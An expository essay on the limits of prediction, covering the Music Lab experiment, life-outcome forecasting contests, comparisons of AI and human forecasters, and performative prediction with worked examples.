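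Songs that did well in the independent group rarely failed in the worlds, and songs that did badly in that group rarely succeeded in the worlds, but almost any other result was possible. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* quotes Watts on a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

When people choose separately, their quirks mostly cancel out, so the total of their choices is easier to predict than any one person's choice. But if they copy one another, the quirks of the first few visitors spread to everyone after them, which makes averages less reliable in a market like this than in the climate.

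Differences between the two experiments are harder to interpret than differences within each. The ranking changed which songs were easiest to find as well as what people knew about others' choices. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) notes that a ranking influenced by popularity can preserve a lead gained by early luck, even if nobody sees the download counts. The visitors also differed, with women and girls making up 36% in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, but they did not test this.

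### Early leaders and better rankings

Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That is true of forecasts made before the market opens, but someone who can watch the first downloads is better placed to predict the outcome.

A simple game shows why. A hat holds two slips of paper, each naming one of two equally good songs. Each visitor draws a slip, downloads that song, and puts the slip back with another naming the same song. After thousands of draws, the first song's share of the downloads settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so nobody can usefully predict it before the first draw. But if the first song has 60 of the first 100 downloads, its final share will probably be between 50% and 69%.

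Ormerod and Glass used the Music Lab data to look for a rule that would pick the winning song early. They waited until the average number of downloads per song was more than 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then checked which song was leading. In four of the eight worlds with a ranking, a single song was leading and went on to win. When they checked, only 4–5% of the downloads had taken place, and the leading song had between 7 and 13.

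In the worlds with unranked counts and among people who chose independently, the rule never found a sole leader that went on to win. Ormerod and Glass say that in the ranked worlds it always narrowed the field to a small group, but in their own table, the eventual winner of one ranked world was among 11 songs tied for third. They also devised the rule on the same data. On two further data sets, it picked the winner once and the runner-up once.

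Other researchers argued that the unpredictability came from the way the site used download counts. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, analysed a model in which the chance that the next download is song i is

pᵢ = vᵢaᵢqᵢ / (v₁a₁q₁ + v₂a₂q₂ + …)

Here v is the visibility of the song's place in the list, a is its initial appeal plus its downloads so far, and q is its quality, defined as the chance that someone who listens to it will download it. If the site ranks songs by downloads, a lucky song's a rises, which raises its v and brings it still more downloads. If the site ranks them by quality, luck can't affect v, and the best song always has the best place. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that the best song's share then approaches 100%. In 400 simulated markets with 50 songs, the best song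 came first every time under the quality ranking, while the download ranking gave widely scattered results.

The operators of a real site don't know how good each song is, but they can estimate it from downloads per listen. If 50 people hear one song and 30 download it, while 500 hear another and 100 download it, the first song is probably better despite having fewer downloads. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues simulated such a site in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2018). The simulation began with ten trial listeners per song and updated the estimates as more people listened, and the estimates soon became accurate.

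The model assumes that a song has the same quality for everyone, and that popularity affects which songs people try but not whether they then download them. If popularity affects that decision too, downloads per listen will partly measure popularity. Van Hentenryck and colleagues acknowledge that in another model, with much stronger social influence, any product can end up with the largest share. But there is some evidence from real people. In *Taming the unpredictability of cultural markets with social influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) randomly varied how a site ranked science stories and whether readers saw other people's ratings. They also concluded that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable.

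The design of a platform therefore partly determines how predictable its market is. A company that controls the ranking can make hits easier to forecast by steering people towards certain songs. A forecaster outside the company has to know the ranking rule, and methods that used to work can fail when the rule changes.

### Predicting a teenager's life

Researchers can't create copies of a person's life, so they can run a contest in which many teams receive the same records and predict outcomes that the organisers have withheld. The outcome is at least as predictable as the best score indicates, but better predictions may be possible.

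*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the best-known contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used a survey of more than 4,200 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Using survey data from the child's birth and ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The typical errors in these predictions were respectively 12%, 10% and less than 2% smaller than those from guessing the average for every family.

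A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. When one method predicted a child's outcome badly, the others usually did too.

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 from the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models and used one part of the data to pick the best. They then scored that model on another part, so that a model that had only been lucky would lose its advantage.

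The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a model that used only the most informative variable, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or that the survey had measured before:

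| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning model | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Cantrell and colleagues found that a two-variable model of height also reached 0.62, using the child's sex and the child's height at age 9 relative to other children. A model that used only sex did much worse than the complex models.

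Outcomes that combined several answers were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Outcomes about only a parent had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about only the teenager. This may be because parents' lives are more settled, but the survey data can't rule out other differences between the two groups of questions.

The automated models performed about as well as the contest winners on the five outcomes the two projects share, although an automated procedure might do worse than a team working on one outcome. Cantrell and colleagues used only half the families and are keeping the other half for a final check.

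### Who will have a child?

A Dutch contest called PreFer offered far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023. All of them used a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children. A smaller group also used government registers of the whole population, which cover income, jobs, education, addresses, and links between relatives, colleagues and neighbours.

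The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecaster needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Predicting births only for a few obvious cases gives low recall, and predicting one for everybody gives low precision.

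| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling on F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey model scored higher partly because a larger share of people in the survey had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to get. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that includes 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model's squared errors were about a quarter smaller.

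The best models scored three times as high as a baseline that used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This comparison overstates how well they did, because the baseline predicted a birth only when it estimated the chance at above 50%, which was rare. Predicting a birth for everyone would have beaten that baseline, with an F1 of 0.36 on the survey and 0.26 on the registers. A baseline that used only what people said about whether and when they hoped to have a child was much harder to beat. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and 62% of the submitted models did not beat it.

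### Why more data stopped helping

When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes, it improved little beyond about 100,000 people. Its F1 was 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's, and training on thousands of times more people raised it by only 0.09. The survey model levelled off at about 1,000 people, but this is weaker evidence of a plateau because the largest sample had only 1,688.

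Data on more people helps a program learn how the recorded facts relate to births. Once it has learned that well, more records of the same kind add almost nothing. Suppose 40% of 30-year-old married women with one child and a certain income have another child within three years. A bigger sample can make the program's estimate of that percentage more precise, but it can't show which women will have another child. To predict that, the program needs another fact about each woman, such as whether she wants a second child.

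Unlike the registers, the survey recorded people's stated intentions about having children. Without those answers, the best survey model's F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The answers also revealed some pregnancies that had already begun, which made those births easy to predict.

The teams' five best models in the register test all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Combining the predictions of several models didn't help, but combining survey and register data helped a little. When Sivak and colleagues gave the register model's predictions to the survey model, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of record.

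### How the ceiling was built

Low scores alone can't show how much of the error is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated part of it by simulating a population in which chance was the only obstacle to prediction:

1. They drew artificial people from real survey respondents, keeping each one's age, partnership status and wish for a child within three years.
2. Simulated people with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive every month. The program gave each of them a monthly chance of conceiving, drawn at random from medical data and declining with age. It also decided at random when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth.
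3. Nobody else had a child, except through contraceptive failure, which struck partnered people at random. It accounted for 1% of births in one version and 17% in another. The second figure is the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.
4. They fitted a simple model to some of the simulated people, using the same three facts, and scored it on the rest. The model had every fact that mattered, so only chance could make it wrong.

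The resulting F1 is the ceiling. With 1% of births from contraceptive failure, it was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. With 17%, it was 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers.

The ceiling is high partly because three years is a long time to try for a baby. To give birth within that time, a couple has to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. If their chance of conceiving is 20% each month, only about 0.2% of couples would fail to conceive by then. If it is 5%, 25% would fail. Luck in conceiving therefore matters most for less fertile couples, and it would matter more in a one-year forecast.

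The true ceiling could be higher than this figure, because some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random might be predictable from health records or genes. But the simulation also assumes that people never change their minds, that those who want a child start trying at once, and that people without a partner don't find one. In real life these things are uncertain too, so Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower.

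### What the gap may contain

On the survey, the best model matches the ceiling model's precision of 91%, but its recall is 66%, compared with 83–98% for the ceiling model. The gap therefore consists of births that the best model failed to predict.

Some of the missed births may belong to people who met a partner, changed their minds or found a secure job after 2020. The best register model correctly predicted fewer of the births that came later in the three years, as one would expect if later events mattered. Given what anyone knew in 2020, many of these events could count as chance that the simulation leaves out. Other missed births may reflect facts that existed in 2020 but were absent from the data. The teams' registers left out medical treatment and prescriptions, for example, and neither data source included genetic data. Better methods might also find more in the data the teams had.

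The size of the survey gap is uncertain because the test included only 395 people. The best score could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.83, and the lower ceiling from 0.81 to 0.92. If many births result from contraceptive failure, the best survey model may already be close to the limit. The register gap is much clearer, but its ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows whether each person wants a child, which the registers don't record.

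### Unpredictable lives or missing data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that the Fragile Families scores don't show that life is unpredictable. To conclude that, researchers would have to show that the best models used the data nearly as well as possible and that no important information was missing. The contest had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families, which is too few to learn complicated patterns. The families were also poorer than average, and adolescence is a volatile time of life.

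Other outcomes have proved more predictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s that reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages, and another that predicted with high accuracy which students would drop out.

The best evidence that the data lack important information comes from interviews. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported on interviews in 40 of the Fragile Families households, which concentrated on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some of the survey's variables were too coarse or contained mistakes. The survey also left out important facts, such as the support one girl received from people outside her family, whose help might explain why her grades were better than predicted. Some important events also happened after the last survey interview used for the predictions. Better surveys could fix the first two problems, but no survey can record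 an event that hasn't happened yet. The interviews can't show how much each problem contributed to the errors, because a researcher who already knows a child's grades can usually find something that seems to explain them.

Newer AI models might also find patterns that the contests missed. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods that were widely available when they began. Each of their models used at most 50 variables. A program picked these by how closely each one tracked the outcome on its own, so it could miss variables that matter only in combination. They did not test language models, or models such as TabPFN that have already trained on many other tables of data, so it is unknown how well these would predict the 484 outcomes.

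PreFer included two newer approaches, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on life histories and a language model that read the records as text. Both had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method. But this was only one outcome, and the language model was a small one from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

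The contests are better evidence that the data omit important information than that lives are inherently unpredictable. But some of what the data omit had not happened yet when the forecasts were made, and the Music Lab experiment shows that other people's choices can decide an outcome after the forecast. A better model can't recover information missing from its input, so for forecasts several years ahead, new kinds of data seem more likely to help than a new model or more records of the same kind.

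### AI that scores or sorts people

Agencies already use predictive models in child protection, criminal justice, education and medicine, but the contests don't measure how accurate those models are. Agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead and have records on more people, which should make the task easier. But their records may contain less about each person, and they have to apply patterns from past years to new cases, whereas the contests tested models on people from the same generation as those in the training data.

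A model with scores like these would make many mistakes about individuals. Among 1,000 people like those in the PreFer registers, about 150 have a child. The best model would identify 96 of them, miss 54 and wrongly pick 79 others. If an employer used such a model to guess which staff would soon take parental leave, nearly half of its picks would be wrong. The practice might also be illegal or unfair.

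A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 10% of the families in a town will fall behind on their rent, and a model picks out a tenth of the families, of whom 30% will fall behind. Its R² is only about 0.05, yet a charity that offered advice to those families would reach three times as many in need as it would by choosing at random. Seven out of ten of the families it advised would not have fallen behind, but the advice would do them little harm. But if a landlord used the same list to refuse tenants, seven out of ten refusals would be mistakes.

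A prediction can be accurate enough to justify offering someone help but not penalizing them. An AI system that sorts people should therefore give a probability instead of a label, so that whoever acts on it can weigh the harm a wrong prediction would do. More computing power won't necessarily improve the sorting, since a model with one variable did nearly as well as the winner on most of the 484 outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues advise policymakers to measure a model's accuracy and how much it improves on a simple rule before relying on it. A model that is accurate on average can still do badly for some groups, and Freiesleben and Zezulka expect those groups to be large.

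## Human and AI forecasters of world events

Unlike the teams that had to predict school grades and births from fixed records, someone who forecasts an election or the oil price can look for new information and revise the forecast. For a long time this freedom didn't seem to help much. From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 political and economic experts. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

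Some people do much better. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who helped lead the winning team, picked out roughly the most accurate 2% each year and called them superforecasters. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. So the regular forecasters had not reached the limit of what anyone could foresee at 60 days.

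### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model with a program that guides its research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the start-up Cassi AI's system. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

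Simpler systems can also do well. The forecasting website Metaculus runs bots that search the news once and then follow a page of instructions. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come true. The instructions add that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot does this five times and combines the results.

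Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, but the AI forecasts were far cheaper than the usual forecast from human superforecasters, which can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

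Speed also lets an AI system read things that a person would skip. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one contest question.

### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is an adviser, runs a contest called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from databases, such as records of share prices and armed conflicts. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

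By July 2026 the institute could no longer detect a difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. The data are also consistent with a modest human lead. In preliminary results on the database questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

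In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. The score for a yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what then happened. A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots gave it about 49%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages:

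| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in summer 2026. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, probably because the weaker bots lowered its score.

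ForecastBench's human baseline is weaker than the one at Metaculus. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The professionals at Metaculus answered the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and could talk to one another. The result was still close to a draw, which makes parity between humans and AI on questions a few months ahead much more credible.

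### Leaked answers and copied prices

A language model tested on past events may have read about them during training, or may find the outcomes in a search. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and gives the bots only an hour and a half to answer each question.

Entrants answering live questions can still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows every entrant the market price, which is in effect the bettors' probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an entrant would get by submitting that price unchanged. On the contest's scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores about 50. Copying the price scores 70.9, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly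 worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

Yet some developers have made money betting against such prices. One at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A bettor can pick the few markets where the price looks wrong, while a contest entrant must answer every question, including many that are nearly settled. Winners are also more likely than losers to report their results.

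Researchers who don't want to wait for events can ask about the past and hide what came later. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026 and gave them to eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They took three precautions:

1. They used models whose main training data ended before that date. Without search, the best model scored only 55 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, so the models evidently hadn't memorised the outcomes.
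2. They drew half of the search results from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before the date.
3. They took the other half from the live web, after another model had checked each page. This model saw neither the question nor the answer, and withheld any page that contained later information or had an unclear date. When they rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully, 14 that had passed turned out to reveal something later.

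They also blocked prediction-market sites so the AI systems couldn't look up the price. On the 54 questions with a market price, the leading systems still matched the market. The sample is small, but this suggests that these systems can do more than copy. Even the best system's squared error, however, was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%, and on about a quarter of the questions the systems did worse on average than a 50% answer would have.

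### "If X happens" and "if we do X"

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. It is easy to mistake for a causal forecast, which is what someone choosing an action needs. Imagine 100 elections, half of them in countries with weak economies:

| Economy before the election | Winner | Elections | Recessions the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition | 40 | 28 |
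| Weak | Government | 10 | 7 |
| Strong | Opposition | 10 | 1 |
| Strong | Government | 40 | 4 |

A recession follows 29 of the 50 opposition victories and 11 of the 50 government victories, so the correct conditional forecasts are 58% if the opposition wins and 22% if the government wins. But whoever wins, the risk is 70% in a weak economy and 10% in a strong one. The forecasts differ because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weak, so voting for the government because of them would not make a recession less likely.

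Prediction markets have trouble with this because they can pay out only on what happens. AI systems might do better by comparing cases that match in every other relevant respect, as the table does for the economy. In a November 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see causal forecasts as combinations of conditional ones. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The forecaster would have to include everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and holding the wrong things fixed can also mislead. For example, if a policy prevents recessions by creating jobs, comparing countries with equal employment will hide its effect.

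Even on ordinary conditional forecasts, AI systems did significantly worse than on standard questions when the institute tested them about a year before that post. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, but a proper measurement was months away. The contests therefore don't show that an AI system matching human forecasters on ordinary questions can also match them at choosing actions.

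### Replaying a game with one change

Causal forecasts are hard to check in the real world, so the institute tests them in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop a game between computer players at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on it. To score a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing, such as making one civilisation a republic or giving it 500 extra gold, and let the copy run on.

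The forecasts got worse with distance even without any change. Across nine models, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the models' average at both longer distances. The models read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the poor forecasts.

When Lee and colleagues told the models about the change, all nine made forecasts closer to the altered game's outcome than their original forecasts, which is a low standard to meet. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.169 on the original questions and 0.360 on those about the new republic. Its score was 0.165 when an empty condition replaced the change, so the wording alone did not explain the worse result.

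These trials are small, and the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Each version of the game ran only once, so a difference between two versions might be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest running each version many times to show how often an outcome follows, as the eight worlds of the Music Lab did. The computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas people may change their behaviour in response to a new policy or to the forecast itself.

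### Long-range forecasts and sudden breaks

Most forecasting contests cover weeks or months, because long-range forecasts can take decades to score. One of the longer tests comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. These results cover three years at most and include only human forecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

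*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gives a specific reason to doubt AI forecasts at longer range. In the study, language models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until something breaks the trend, as in epidemics and housing bubbles, and gave a range of possible values instead of a single probability. In forecasts of Freeciv games, more capable models did better at 30 turns ahead but worse at 210, because they raised the top of their range to follow growth that later stopped.

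To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. More capable models again did worse. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models did better, so the fall alone wasn't enough to make them do worse. More capable models also did worse on real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation.

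Yes/no questions can hide this weakness. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a day. One forecaster expects 5,000 cases a day in a month's time and another expects 500,000, but the outbreak fades to 200. If both gave a 90% probability that daily cases would exceed 1,000, they get the same poor Brier score. Yet the second forecaster's error was about 100 times as large, which matters a great deal to someone who used that forecast to order hospital beds.

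The models usually saw only unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date for COVID-19, more capable models did better again, but naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A system that searches for background information might avoid some of these errors, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will avoid them automatically.

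### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI itself, expecting too little progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. Across AI advances that did occur, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

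Forecasters have continued to give low odds to events that then happened. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one won soon afterward.

Some experts reply that these misses may be a single mistake. If ten advances each had a 5% chance and were independent, the chance of all ten happening would be about one in 10 trillion. If all ten depended on the general pace of AI progress, it could be as high as one in 20, and a good forecaster should expect to be that unlucky now and then. Lists of failures also leave out the forecasts that came true.

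The reply is convincing for forecasts that people made at the same time, such as those of 2022, but less so for errors that continued for years. Forecasters who underestimated progress in 2023 could have raised their estimates for 2024, and those who underestimated it again had not learned enough from the first error. The repeated errors should count as more than one error, but far fewer than the number of questions.

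One possible cause is that forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works well elsewhere but badly when a technology keeps improving quickly. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, which was close. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. That forecast may still prove right, because AI could match their score before beating it.

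Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Anyone using such a system to plan AI policy should therefore separately check its assumptions about the pace of progress.

### Why parity doesn't reveal the ceiling

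Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible and good human forecasters are already close to the limit. Parity between AI and these forecasters in 2026 would be consistent with their view, but also with AI improving steadily and happening to pass the human level that year.

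A score alone can't show whether a forecaster's errors come from chance or from missed information. If an event has an 80% chance given everything anyone could know, a forecaster who says 80% will have an average Brier score of 0.16, and nobody can do better. Another forecaster may also score 0.16 by saying 80% about events whose outcomes were already clear from documents that nobody had read. Human and AI forecasters often read the same news and see the same market prices, so they may miss the same things. Sivak and colleagues could simulate a population in which chance was the only obstacle to predicting births, but nobody has a comparable model of wars and elections.

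Some of the remaining errors are avoidable. Wang and colleagues found AI systems that relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a consensus that proved wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Telling the Future adds that AI systems can't always open web pages that people can read. Fixing these faults should improve the scores, but nobody knows by how much.

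If AI systems clearly beat the best human teams on new questions, Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction will have failed. If the systems' scores level off near the human teams' scores, the cause could still be shared sources or methods rather than chance. Researchers could test this by giving the systems information that other forecasters lack, as Mantic does with paywalled data, and seeing whether their scores rise again.

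## AI systems in use, and how the world reacts to them

Unlike most entrants in a forecasting contest, a route app affects what it forecasts. If it forecasts light traffic on a road and drivers believe it, they fill the road. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this objection and a partial answer to it from the 1950s in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

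### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (for prices) and Herbert Simon (for elections) showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). If forecasts and outcomes are both on a scale from 0 to 1, the graph of R is a curve from the left side of a square to the right side. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

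*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple model of an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. In the model, publishing ŷ changes the chance to

0.9 − 1.6(ŷ − 0.5)²

If the forecaster publishes 90%, the chance falls to 64% and the forecast is badly wrong, but a published forecast of 77.7% is accurate because the chance then falls to 77.7%.

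The proof fails if the curve jumps. Suppose regulators rescue a bank whenever the published chance of failure is 50% or more, and the bank fails otherwise. A forecast of 50% or more then leads to a rescue and a lower one to a failure, so no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that social reactions are seldom continuous and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. That objection seems strongest where a few powerful people decide. Thousands of drivers, by contrast, change route at different thresholds, so their total response is fairly smooth.

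The theorem also shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond.

### Retraining until the forecast fits

When a model becomes inaccurate, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining leads to a forecast that fits the world's reaction to it. In their framework, the data depend on the model in use. A model is stable if it is the best possible model for the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

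They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the world responds to the model. Changing the model's settings by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. The size of the shift is the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old data into the new. The other two terms describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training minimises. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best settings, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a setting moves by one unit. When γ/β is large, a shift in the data moves the best settings only a little. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

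In the route app's case, let θ be its forecast for a road, in cars per minute, and suppose drivers respond so that the actual traffic is 80 + bθ. A negative b means that a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. Each day the app forecasts the traffic that it saw the day before:

| Day | b = −0.5 | b = −1.5 | b = −1.5, moving 40% of the way |
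|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 32 |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 32 |

With b = −0.5, the forecasts settle at 53.3, where forecast and traffic agree. With b = −1.5, forecast and traffic would also agree at 32, but each update overshoots that value by more than the last, and the next step would give negative traffic. Traffic on a real road can't be negative, so the app would end up alternating between forecasts of 0 and 80 and be wrong every day.

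As a remedy, the app in the last column moves its forecast only 40% of the way towards the traffic it observed. It then reaches 32 in one step from any starting point. Its engineers would have to know b to choose exactly 40%, but steps of that size converge for any b between −4 and 1, so a rough idea of the response is enough to make the forecast converge. Small steps don't stop errors from growing when the response is strongly self-reinforcing. With b = 1.5, errors grow by 50% at each full update and by 20% at each partial one.

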